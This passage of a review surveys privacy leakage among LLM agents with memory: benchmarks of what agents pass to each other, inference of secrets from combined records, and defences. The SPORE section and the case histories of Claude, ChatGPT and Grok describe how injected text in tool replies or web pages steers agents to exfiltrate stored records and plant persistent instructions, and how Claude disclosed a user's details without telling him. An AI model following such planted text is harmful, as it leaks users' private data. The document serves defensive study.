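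The averages also give each kind of placement equal weight, although some are much more common than others. In a six-agent star, only a third of pairs include the hub, but they account for two-thirds of the average. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers Llama's figure for the star from 23.2% to 18.0% and raises the circle's from 17.0% to 19.2%, which puts the circle above the star. Distance mattered less with DeepSeek. In its six-agent chain, 13.8% of items crossed one link from the end of the chain, and 6.4% crossed all five.

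Leakage rose sharply in the first two or three rounds and levelled off by the third or fourth. An item can cross only one link per round, so an attacker three links away can't receive anything from the target before round three. In most of these small networks, the target's first message can reach everyone by then. Liu, Cao and colleagues explain that the agents mostly repeat what they have already seen after that. Because the question stays the same, the target also has little reason to bring up new details. Ending these conversations after five rounds would therefore have prevented little leakage.

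Dates and times leaked most often, followed by locations, contact details and organisations' reference numbers. Names leaked much less, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked at all. The categories did not include diagnoses or medication, so the results don't show how easily Ms Adeyemi's notes would spread.

### What agents send each other in ordinary work

MAMA included an agent that was looking for information. AgentLeak measures how much agents share across a set of tasks, half of which involve no attack. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, and domain experts judged only three of them necessary for the task. The researchers gave each task to a single agent and to a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. Tests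 with five models from 2024 produced 4,979 usable runs. A run counted as leaking if at least one unneeded field appeared, even in a paraphrase.

Unneeded data appeared in the final output of 43.2% of the single-agent runs and 27.2% of the paired runs. But in the paired runs, it appeared in the messages between the two agents 68.8% of the time and in their shared memory 46.7% of the time. The table gives the results for the pairs by model. Its last column counts runs in which unneeded data appeared in a message or the shared memory but not in the final output.

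| Model | Final output | Messages between agents | Internal leak, clean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 41.7% of all runs leaked somewhere but had a clean final output. These made up about 61% of the runs that leaked, so checking only final outputs would miss more than the 41.7% of violations they conclude it misses. In healthcare, 62.4% of all runs leaked but had a clean final output.

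The researchers point out that the coordinator received a more structured version of the task, which may have made its answers shorter. They did not test a single agent with the same instructions, so the lower rate in the pairs' final outputs doesn't show that adding an agent protects users.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test of four popular frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. The researchers attribute the higher figure in the main experiment to its adversarial scenarios. But their breakdown gives 69.3% for scenarios without an attack and 66.3% for those with the strongest attackers, so something else must explain the gap.

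### Whether internal exposure counts as a leak

A clinic could object that a diagnosis in its billing agent's context is exposure rather than a leak, because both agents belong to the clinic and no outsider has seen it. The comparison with a single agent may also be unfair. AgentLeak doesn't count sensitive data that a single agent holds in its context, but it does count the same data when two agents share the work and one sends it to the other in a message.

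El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by distinguishing three levels of seriousness. At the first, an agent shares more than the task requires, which breaks a policy of data minimization even if no outsider sees the data. At the second, the excess data raises the risk of a later breach, because an attacker may take over the receiving agent or a log may keep the message longer than intended. The third is disclosure, the only level that counts as an actual breach. They say AgentLeak mainly measures the first level and does not count breaches. They add that sharing too much may alone violate the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to build minimization into their systems.

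The reply is sound, but it means we can infer little about harm from the figure of 68.8% without knowing who can read the receiving agent's memory. If the same receptionist supervises both agents at the clinic, nobody new sees the medication note, but if an outside company runs the billing agent, the same message discloses the note to that company.

### Teams of agents that serve several users

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 scenarios in which several colleagues share one system. It labels each fact by whether the task needs it and which users may know it. This follows from contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

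The researchers tested eight models in three designs. In the first, one agent held everyone's data. In the other two, each user had a separate agent with only that user's data, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy, and none had long-term memory. The table shows three of the newer models. A fact counted as a violation if it leaked in any of three runs.

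| Model | Design | Unneeded facts shared | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent | 40.3% | 100% by definition | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| | Coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| | Direct contact | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 19.3% | 100% by definition | 90.6% | 76.3% |
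| | Coordinator | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% |
| | Direct contact | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K3 | One agent | 36.5% | 100% by definition | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| | Coordinator | 35.3% | 16.0% | 80.2% | 54.1% |
| | Direct contact | 19.7% | 15.2% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

The 100% figures come from counting an agent that serves everyone as visible to everyone, so they do not measure what a single agent tells each user. The other results show that separating the data reduces leakage but can cause agents to miss facts they need. With direct contact, Claude Fable 5.1 shared far fewer unneeded facts than it did as a single agent, but it also missed about a third of the facts it needed. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents sharing less overall. Even in the best case, GPT-6 Astra with direct contact, 79.6% of runs either leaked something or missed a required fact.

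Some of these violations are open to dispute. People who checked the labels in part of the benchmark agreed with 86.5% of the labels about what the task needed and 80.6% of the labels about who could know a fact.

In the single-agent design, GPT-5.6 Sol was good at ignoring unrelated information but often failed to remove private details from related information. It shared only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the reason someone was busy, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Ms Adeyemi's surgery is a private detail attached to a needed fact when the scheduler asks the billing agent about her knee check-up.

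Adding memory moved privacy violations from agents' messages into their stored memory. Each GPT-5.6 Sol agent had a private store and access to a shared one. Under the strongest privacy instructions, the rate at which unneeded facts appeared in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because agents could look facts up instead of asking for them. But agents also wrote facts into memory that other users' agents could read. The share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it, depending on the privacy instructions.

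### Secrets that no single record contains

Agents can also reveal a secret that none of them has stored. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which three agents hold separate tables. In this version of the example, someone asks each agent one question about an invented customer number.

| Agent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Customer 123 is John |
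| Sales | Customer 123 bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit |
| Insurance | Customer 123 has no diagnosed heart condition |

The customer number links the three answers. Together they suggest that John is checking himself for an undiagnosed heart problem, although he may have bought the devices for a relative. Each agent read only its own memory and gave an answer that was harmless by itself.

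Giving each agent a separate memory doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because isolation checks the label on each record and no single record contains the secret. Separation can even make the leak harder to notice, since each agent sees only its own part of the conversation.

Mutual information makes the point precisely. I(S; A) measures, in bits, how much learning A reduces uncertainty about a secret S. Suppose S is equally likely to be yes or no. One agent holds A, the result of a fair coin toss. Another holds B, which is the same as A if the secret is no and the opposite if it is yes. Then

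I(S; A) = I(S; B) = 0, but I(S; A, B) = 1 bit

Two agents can each hold a value that reveals nothing about a secret on its own, even if published, but anyone who sees both values can work out the secret. A privacy guarantee for each agent alone therefore doesn't extend to the agents as a team.

Patil and colleagues tested whether agents could recognise such attacks across 119 scenarios, which included sensitive and harmless combinations. The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results apply to a well-informed attacker. The table shows how often the attacker failed to learn the secret, and then how often a harmless request succeeded.

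| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List of sensitive combinations and own past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also estimating what the questioner knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Pooling histories, with any agent able to refuse | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

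With reasoning alone, Qwen let 68.9% of the sensitive requests succeed, the same share as the harmless ones. The sensitive requests it appeared to block may therefore have failed for ordinary reasons. Gemini showed the same pattern. GPT-5 did better, stopping most attacks with only the list and its own history.

Pooling histories gave the best balance for Gemini, but it weakens the separation between the agents. Their tables stay separate, but each voting agent sees the questions and answers from all the others, which puts the pieces of the secret in one place. Every defence except reasoning alone also had a list of the combinations to protect. An operator can't write a complete list without knowing which facts will later become sensitive together.

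The same thing can happen over time within an assistant's memory of one user. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, the user comes across a directory that says the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant can then work out that the user is going to counselling on that date, and might say so even when asked only for a packing list.

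MemJoin is a set of 288 invented cases in which several conversations together reveal a secret but no single conversation does. Its developers tested six memory systems with the model Qwen3.5-9B, giving the model an ordinary task that did not require the secret. A case counted as a leak if the answer stated the whole secret, including the person, service, place and date, in at least two of three attempts. Depending on the memory system, 5.9% to 13.9% of cases leaked. The rate was 22.9% when the model read the full conversations and zero when it had no history.

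Isolating memories by user would not have helped, because every record belonged to the same user. Isolating them by session would have kept the conversations apart but eliminated long-term memory. The study used only open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often the strongest commercial models would do this.

Disclosure depended as much on the links between records as on the facts in them. The researchers replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several records with labels unique to each clause, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% in the memory system A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% in MemGPT. A filter that searches only for sensitive words would have rated the records equally risky before and after this change.

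Masking personal details eliminated disclosure with both systems, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2% with A-Mem and from 18.1% to 7.0% with MemGPT. Retrieving one record instead of up to five also eliminated disclosure and lowered completion less. A second model that checked the finished answers removed nearly all disclosures without lowering completion, but it had information about what each task allowed the assistant to share.

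### Sparser networks

The MAMA results support keeping an agent with sensitive data several links away from any agent an attacker might control, so Liu, Cao and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks. But they measured only leakage, not how much these networks would hinder the team's work. Agents that need to cooperate closely also have to be neighbours, and neighbours in a sparse network still leaked about a quarter of the private items with Llama.

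PiSAs complicates this advice. In its direct-contact design, any agent could message any other, as in a complete network, while its coordinator design resembled a star. All eight models shared fewer unneeded facts with direct contact, averaging 19.0% compared with 26.4% through a coordinator, although the MAMA averages suggest that direct contact should leak more. The average share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user was about the same, at 16.3% with direct contact and 15.3% through a coordinator. An unused link leaks nothing, whereas a coordinator handles every message, so a designer needs to know what the agents send as well as which links exist.

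### Smaller messages

The scheduler could avoid most of the problem by asking only whether Ms Adeyemi's insurance covers a check-up on the new date. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for private communication between agents, gives a similar example in which the agents know why their users are busy, but the coordinator needs only one time that works. In this design, the application decides what an agent may disclose. This matters because an attacker who controlled the receiving agent would ask for everything.

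El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a program that masked unneeded fields in messages and shared memory. Across 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, strict settings that blocked all sharing of sensitive data reduced task success to between 35% and 65%. A filter on final outputs removed 98% of the leakage in those outputs but had no effect on internal messages. Instructions to protect privacy reduced internal leakage only from 31% to 29%.

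The masking program was given the fields each task needed, which experts had already marked. A deployed system would have to identify them for every new request. It would also have to consider the recipient, since one agent may need a field that another should not receive. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) criticises existing defences for agent teams because none bases its main decision on who will receive the information.

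A message that omits private information can still reveal it through its wording. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) calls this selection-channel leakage. Suppose the scheduler normally writes "unavailable on Tuesday" but writes "unavailable" whenever the reason is medical. Neither message mentions health, but another agent could learn what the shorter one means. To prevent this, the sender's choice of wording must not depend on the private reason.

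### Training agents to pass on less

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied chains in which each agent passes its output to the next. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ and produces an output Oᵢ. If the secrets are independent and each output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret, they derive this limit on what the final output reveals about all N secrets:

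I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

If every agent has the same leakage limit ε, the total leakage is at most 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage can grow rapidly along a chain and that early agents need the strictest control.

However, the formula gives only a maximum, which actual leakage may not reach. If the agents' other inputs are independent of the secrets and of earlier messages, a standard result in information theory gives a much lower maximum. An agent can't add information about an earlier secret just by processing a message, so the total can't exceed ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five agents with equal limits. Leakage could grow faster than this only if other inputs helped later agents interpret the messages they receive, as the two coin values do in the earlier example.

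Their remedy is to penalize the agents during training for outputs that reveal secrets. A second neural network estimates the mutual information between each output and the corresponding secret, and training reduces that estimate while rewarding correct answers. The table shows results on medical questions for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Agents in the chain | Secrets protected, ordinary training | Secrets protected, privacy training | Harmless tasks completed, ordinary training | Harmless tasks completed, privacy training |
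|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 81% | 95% | 89% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 21% | 70% | 87% | 81% |

Privacy training substantially improved protection at every chain length but lowered task success by about six percentage points. Longer chains still protected secrets less well, and in chains of five agents, 30% of attempts to learn a secret succeeded. The experiments used only small open models, the largest with seven billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's weights and examples of the secrets during training, so a clinic that can access a commercial model only through an API could not use it.

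## Extraction through tools and web pages when memory is isolated

An outsider who can't search Ms Adeyemi's records may be able to make her scheduling agent send them. When she asks to move her knee check-up, the agent legitimately retrieves her records and then contacts the booking service. Text from that service, or from a web page the agent reads, could make it include the records in its next request, which would send them outside the clinic.

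This attack violates the assumption that only the owner receives the agent's outputs. Isolation still limits each theft to the records of the person whose agent read the hostile text, but a tool that serves every patient can collect their records one patient at a time.

### An attacker who controls a tool

Gao and colleagues built such an attack and called it SPORE, the same name as an unrelated attack by Cui and colleagues. The attacker is a developer whose tool the agent already uses. The developer can't see the agent's instructions, its model or the victim's memory, and doesn't know what subjects the memory covers. But anyone can open an ordinary account with the same agent, so the developer can open one, fill its memory with other documents and practise the attack on it.

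The attack requires an agent that uses each tool reply as its next memory search, so the attacker can choose which records it retrieves. If the booking service returned a phrase about low mood instead of a list of free slots, the search would retrieve the note about Ms Adeyemi's depression medication. The attacker would then only need the agent to include the note in its next call to the tool.

### Why older attacks work badly through a tool

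Gao and colleagues adapted three attacks on shared memory (MEXTRA, RAG-Thief and IKEA) by putting both the anchor and the command in the tool's reply. The command must now make the agent call the tool again and pass the records along, so it is more complicated and harder to keep from interfering with the search. They also tried to optimize the command's wording automatically, but commands that disturbed the search less also controlled the agent less often.

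An attacker who controls a tool also can't send messages at will. A hostile weather service can attack only when someone asks about the weather, and the agent's limit on tool calls keeps each attack short. An attack that reaches the limit ends with an error message, which may alert the user. In the experiments, none of the older attacks left the user with a proper answer.

### Instructions that stay in memory

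SPORE sends the command once, in the tool's first reply. The command stays in the conversation transcript, which the model rereads at every step, so later replies can consist of just an anchor. The attacker's software chooses each anchor based on the records it has already received. It may pick a record at the edge of a known topic to find that record's neighbours, or a keyword far from everything found so far to reach a new topic. It switches between these methods after four attempts in a row bring nothing new.

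Shortly before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool sends text that makes the agent answer the user's original question and keep an instruction to resume later. If the instruction stays in the conversation, the user's next questions can restart the extraction, even if they are about other subjects. If the agent saves the instruction to long-term memory, the extraction can restart in a new conversation whenever a memory search retrieves it. Isolation doesn't exclude the saved instruction, because it is labeled as the user's.

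The researchers gave each test agent 200 records from online conversations between patients and doctors, and set it to retrieve three at a time. The table shows the share of records that reached the attacker.

| What the user did | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool 200 times | 80.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| Used it 20 times, with other questions in the same conversations | 47.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
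| Used it 5 times, with other questions in the same conversations | 25.0% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| Used it once, with other questions in the same conversation | 14.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Used it once, then asked 200 routine questions in new conversations | 76.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

With 200 tool uses on GPT-5 mini, RAG-Thief recovered 30.0% of the records, IKEA 12.5% and MEXTRA 3.0%. With 20 uses, RAG-Thief recovered 21.5%, a little under half of SPORE's total. The paper's results for these older attacks aren't entirely consistent. Its comparison of retrieval settings reports all three below 10%, even at the setting where RAG-Thief had recovered 30.0%.

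With persistence, the attacker received 28 records on GPT-5 mini after one use of the tool. The user's question and the tool's five replies could retrieve at most 18, so the extraction must have resumed during later questions. When the instruction was in long-term memory, one use recovered almost as much as 200 uses without persistence.

That last result depends on what the user asks next. The attacker had saved the instruction as part of a routine exchange about the user's plans, and the 200 follow-up questions were on the same subject. When the questions were less closely related, the share of records recovered fell to 42.0%.

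Both persistence and SPORE's way of choosing anchors improved extraction. When Gao and colleagues let the older attacks send the command separately too, those attacks levelled off after about 100 tool uses, and by 200 uses SPORE had collected nearly twice as many records.

SPORE usually recovered the records almost word for word. It recovered less from a memory system that summarizes conversations and controls when to search, getting 55.0% of the medical records and 26.5% of a second collection made up of everyday conversations. It also recovered less when the agent retrieved fewer records at a time, about 60% with two records per search compared with 90.5% with six.

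If a malicious tool requires a login, the agent may present a token that identifies the user, and the tool's developer can then attach a name to everything the tool receives. A booking company would normally have Ms Adeyemi's name anyway, but a weather service would not.

### Defences against SPORE and the limits of the tests

Gao and colleagues tested two defences against SPORE on GPT-5 mini with 200 tool uses. Telling the agent not to transmit private data reduced the share of records recovered from 80.0% to 32.5%, and using a second model to screen the tool's replies for hidden instructions reduced it to 54.0%. Against RAG-Thief, an older attack, the same defences reduced the share from 30.0% to 1.5% and 10.0% respectively, so an operator who tested only that attack would have thought them much stronger. The researchers attribute the difference to the automated search they used to choose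 SPORE's wording, which is designed to find text that gets past such defences.

The paper recommends extending isolation to tools. Software would classify records by sensitivity and give each tool only the records it is authorized to receive. A booking service could then receive an appointment time but not a note about medication. The paper does not test this approach, which would require software outside the model to block transfers based on the records' sensitivity labels.

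The main experiments used agents the researchers built themselves, with small memories and models that are no longer the strongest available. The researchers also assumed that the operator had installed the hostile tool. The user might notice something wrong, since only 61.5% of requests to GPT-5 mini in the 200-use test ended with a proper answer, compared with 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gao and colleagues also ran SPORE on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory. They used their own agents and the same medical dataset, so no real user's data was at risk. SPORE recovered 53.0% of the records on Dify and 60.5% on Coze with frequent use, 46.5% and 67.5% with occasional use within a conversation, and 34.0% and 29.5% with one use followed by new conversations. The paper describes most of these results as above 50%, but only three of the six are.

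### The Memory Heist

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) demonstrated a similar leak in the ordinary Claude app, without a hostile tool or any optional features. Each day, Claude's memory system condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user and adds them to every new conversation. Claude can also search the full conversation history. Because the basic facts about a user are already in the context, an attacker can reach them without steering a search.

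Paul considers the memory system secure, so he looked for a way to extract data through Claude's web tool, which only reads pages. To read a page, the tool must send the page's address to the site that hosts it, so an address containing a secret delivers the secret to that site. Anthropic had anticipated this and limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from a page Claude had already opened. When Paul asked Claude to open an address ending in his own name, the tool blocked the request.

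The rule about links still allowed data to leak. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with another set of links. Claude spelled out Paul's name by following the links for its letters in order, and the site's log recorded every step. The tool had permission to open each address, and Claude's choice of links carried the information. With 27 links on a page, each choice conveys one character, or about 4.75 bits (log₂ 27). A ten-character name takes ten visits and a 200-character medical note would take 200, so the method suits short facts better than whole records.

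*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that Paul tested on his own account. Claude ignored crude instructions to reveal secrets, so Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check that required AI assistants to identify their users. The site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. Claude disclosed Paul's full name, employer and home town, and gave him no sign that it had done so. A test on one account can't show how often the attack would succeed.

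Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, reported that Anthropic paid no bounty because it said it had already found the problem internally. He also reported that by July 15, 2026, the company had closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had opened. Claude could still open addresses that the user had entered or that a search had returned.

This fix works even if Claude doesn't recognise an attack, but it makes the tool less useful for browsing. It also relies on the user's message being trustworthy. Willison (2025) had earlier pointed out that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, so an address hidden in a document could count as one the user supplied. A developer can guard against this by limiting the tool to approved sites.

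### Earlier leaks from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

The best-known earlier case is a 2024 attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger described on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A hostile web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. In every later conversation, that instruction made the app send the user's messages to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image. The attack stole new conversations, not existing records, but it could continue indefinitely after a single exposure because the instruction stayed in memory.

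Rehberger reported the leak through images in April 2023. OpenAI added a check on image addresses that December, but only in the web version. The Mac app later launched with the same weakness, which OpenAI fixed in September 2024. Web pages could still write false memories after that fix. Rehberger had reported this problem in May 2024, and OpenAI had classed it as a model safety issue.

In October 2024, Rehberger reported ways around the address check. His later Embrace The Red post, *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, shows that these bypasses could expose existing conversations and memories as well as new messages. He asked OpenAI several times about a fix before publishing the post and received no update. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes another ChatGPT attack, in which a shared file saved instructions that leaked data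 before every answer.

Claude had similar problems when it could run code. Anthropic blocked most internet access from the environment where the code ran, but left its own API reachable. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*, Rehberger made Claude upload data through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic at first ruled his report out of scope, then accepted it as a valid security issue.

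The security company Oasis later combined the same route with hidden instructions in a request. According to Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts*, Claude could collect earlier conversations and upload them as a file in Oasis's demonstration. The attack worked in a default session. Anthropic fixed the flaw that let the hidden instructions in and was still working on the others, according to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*.

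xAI's Grok had a comparable leak, which Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports was still open on August 19, 2026, about two months after the company told xAI that asking Grok to summarize a web page could expose the user's chats.

### Limiting where data can go

The simplest restriction is to limit the agent to a list of trusted sites, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why this falls short. Many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request may start at an approved address and end at an attacker's. A strict list also blocks many harmless pages.

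OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations records public web pages, and ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses in that record. An address that already existed on the public web is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. For any other address, the system tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. However, checking each address doesn't detect information revealed by the sequence of addresses an agent chooses, which is the method Claude used to spell out Paul's name. OpenAI promises only to prevent leaks through the address itself that the user wouldn't notice.

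ChatGPT also has a stricter optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits browsing to saved copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (eWeek, 2026) dates the announcement to February 13, 2026, and *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began extending the setting to personal accounts in June.

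OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that leaves memory unchanged but gives the assistant fewer ways to send anything out. The assistant can still read stored records and encounter hidden instructions, for example in an uploaded file. OpenAI warns that leaks remain possible, especially through connected apps, which the setting doesn't automatically disable in company workspaces.

Restricting which addresses an agent can contact would have stopped most of the product attacks, but it does nothing against SPORE. The clinic's agent has to contact the booking service, so if that service is hostile, the stolen records go to an approved address. The uploads to Anthropic's own interface worked for the same reason. The clinic would also have to restrict what each request contains. Its software could fill in the patient's name, appointment type and time, and reject everything else, including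 free-text notes, which could carry stolen records.

### Keeping memory away from untrusted text

These attacks are possible when an agent can read private data, encounters text from outsiders and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. In August, Willison (2026) concluded that he should look for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected the agents.

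The clinic could divide the scheduler into two agents. One would contact the booking service and have no access to patients' memories. The other would hold the memories and never see the service's text. An ordinary program between them would pass along only a list of dates and times. This would defeat SPORE's method, because the attacker's words would never reach the agent that holds the memories or be used to search them.

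The booking service would still receive the time the patient chose. With 20 slots on offer, that choice reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, far less than a medical note contains. But the agent with the patient's information would miss useful messages, such as a reminder to bring an X-ray. If the clinic let such messages through as free text, they could carry hidden instructions, and the two agents could again leak data despite their separate memories.

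### Asking the user before sending

Confirmation helps only if the user can see what data is about to be sent and recognises that it shouldn't be. A tool request containing Ms Adeyemi's medication note would be easy to reject if the screen showed the whole request. The leak in Paul's attack would be much harder to notice, since each step opened another page on the same site, with an address one letter longer than the last.

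OpenAI warns that repeated false alarms can train users to click through confirmation prompts without thinking. A clinic could reduce this risk by allowing routine bookings automatically and asking for confirmation only when a request contains an unusual field. Ordinary software should decide when to ask, since an agent following hidden instructions might not ask at all.

### Keeping planted instructions out of memory

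SPORE's most efficient version needs the agent to save an instruction in long-term memory, which some products now make harder. In Embrace The Red's April 2026 test, *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, an image containing a puzzle made Claude Opus 4.7 save false facts about the user in 5 of 10 attempts. Every time, the model either detected a possible attack or questioned whether it should save the facts. Rehberger found it harder to make the model save instructions than facts, and noted that Anthropic now tells Claude never to store commands word for word.

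A product can also give saved text less authority. Cisco reported that Anthropic had changed its programming assistant, Claude Code, so that memories no longer appear in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. A planted memory can still mislead the model, but the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction from the developer.

### Models that resist hidden instructions

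Anthropic publishes how often prompt injection succeeds against its models. The rate depends heavily on the task and on how many attempts the attacker gets. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the model's February 2026 system card (Anthropic's safety report), as reported by VentureBeat. The later results come from a general test by the security company Gray Swan, as reported by The Decoder.

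| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
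| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 78.6% within eight attempts. Reaching 78.6% actually took 200 attempts, so the model must resist some attacks consistently while others succeed easily. An average success rate can therefore hide a few attacks that work reliably.

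Opus 5 also blocked every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If attacks actually succeeded 2.3% of the time, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a small weakness. Anthropic reports that, among its safety tests for agents, Opus 5 improved most in resistance to injection. These results date from July 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November system card, which includes newer injection tests.

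The tests measure prompt injection in general, not theft from memory. Gao and colleagues did not try SPORE on any of these models, so its recovery rate on them may be far below 80.0%. But SPORE's attacker can practise against the same agent before attacking anyone, and a fixed set of test attacks may not reflect that.

A clinic's patients all use the same model with the same instructions and the same booking tool, so whether an attack works or fails on Ms Adeyemi's agent, it would probably do the same on many of the others. A 2% success rate therefore wouldn't mean that 2% of the patients have their records leaked.

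## Whether the model itself can keep stored information private

Even if the clinic keeps its memories away from the booking service's text, one of its agents still has to hold them. That agent is allowed to read the note about Ms Adeyemi's depression medication. It may have a good reason to pass the note on, for example to an anaesthetist before an operation, but it should leave the note out of a message to the booking company. Memory isolation can't distinguish between these two cases. In most products, the model decides each time it writes a message or fills in a tool call.

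### Contextual integrity

The usual way to tell these cases apart is contextual integrity, the standard behind the labels in PiSAs. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Her test is whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, not whether the information is secret. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions for sharing). For example, a patient may tell a doctor something on the condition that it stays confidential.

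Dong and colleagues give the example of a postal address, which is appropriate for arranging a delivery but may be inappropriate in a product-support request.

| Parameter | Arranging a delivery | Asking for product support |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer's agent | The customer's agent |
| Recipient | Courier | Support desk |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
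| Transmission principle | Use it to deliver this parcel | Share only what helps to fix the fault |

A rule about home addresses alone would treat a courier's request and a support desk's request the same, so it would either deny the courier an address it needs or give the support desk one it doesn't. Adding the recipient to the rule helps, but only until the desk offers to post a spare part. The desk then needs the address too, although the sender, recipient, subject and type of information haven't changed.

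### The case for relying on the model

Nobody can write all these rules in advance. In *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models use stored memories, invented people have an average of 147 personal details and about 46 tasks each that involve writing to someone. Deciding whether to share each detail in each task takes roughly 6,700 decisions per person, and real users keep adding new details and recipients.

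Broad rules are easier to write but block useful sharing. A ban on sending health information would keep Ms Adeyemi's details from the booking company, but it would also prevent the anaesthetist from learning what medication she takes. Banning all sharing of sensitive data sharply reduced task success in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests. A model, by contrast, can read the request, work out why the recipient wants the information, and handle a recipient that no rule mentions. It can also share only part of a fact.

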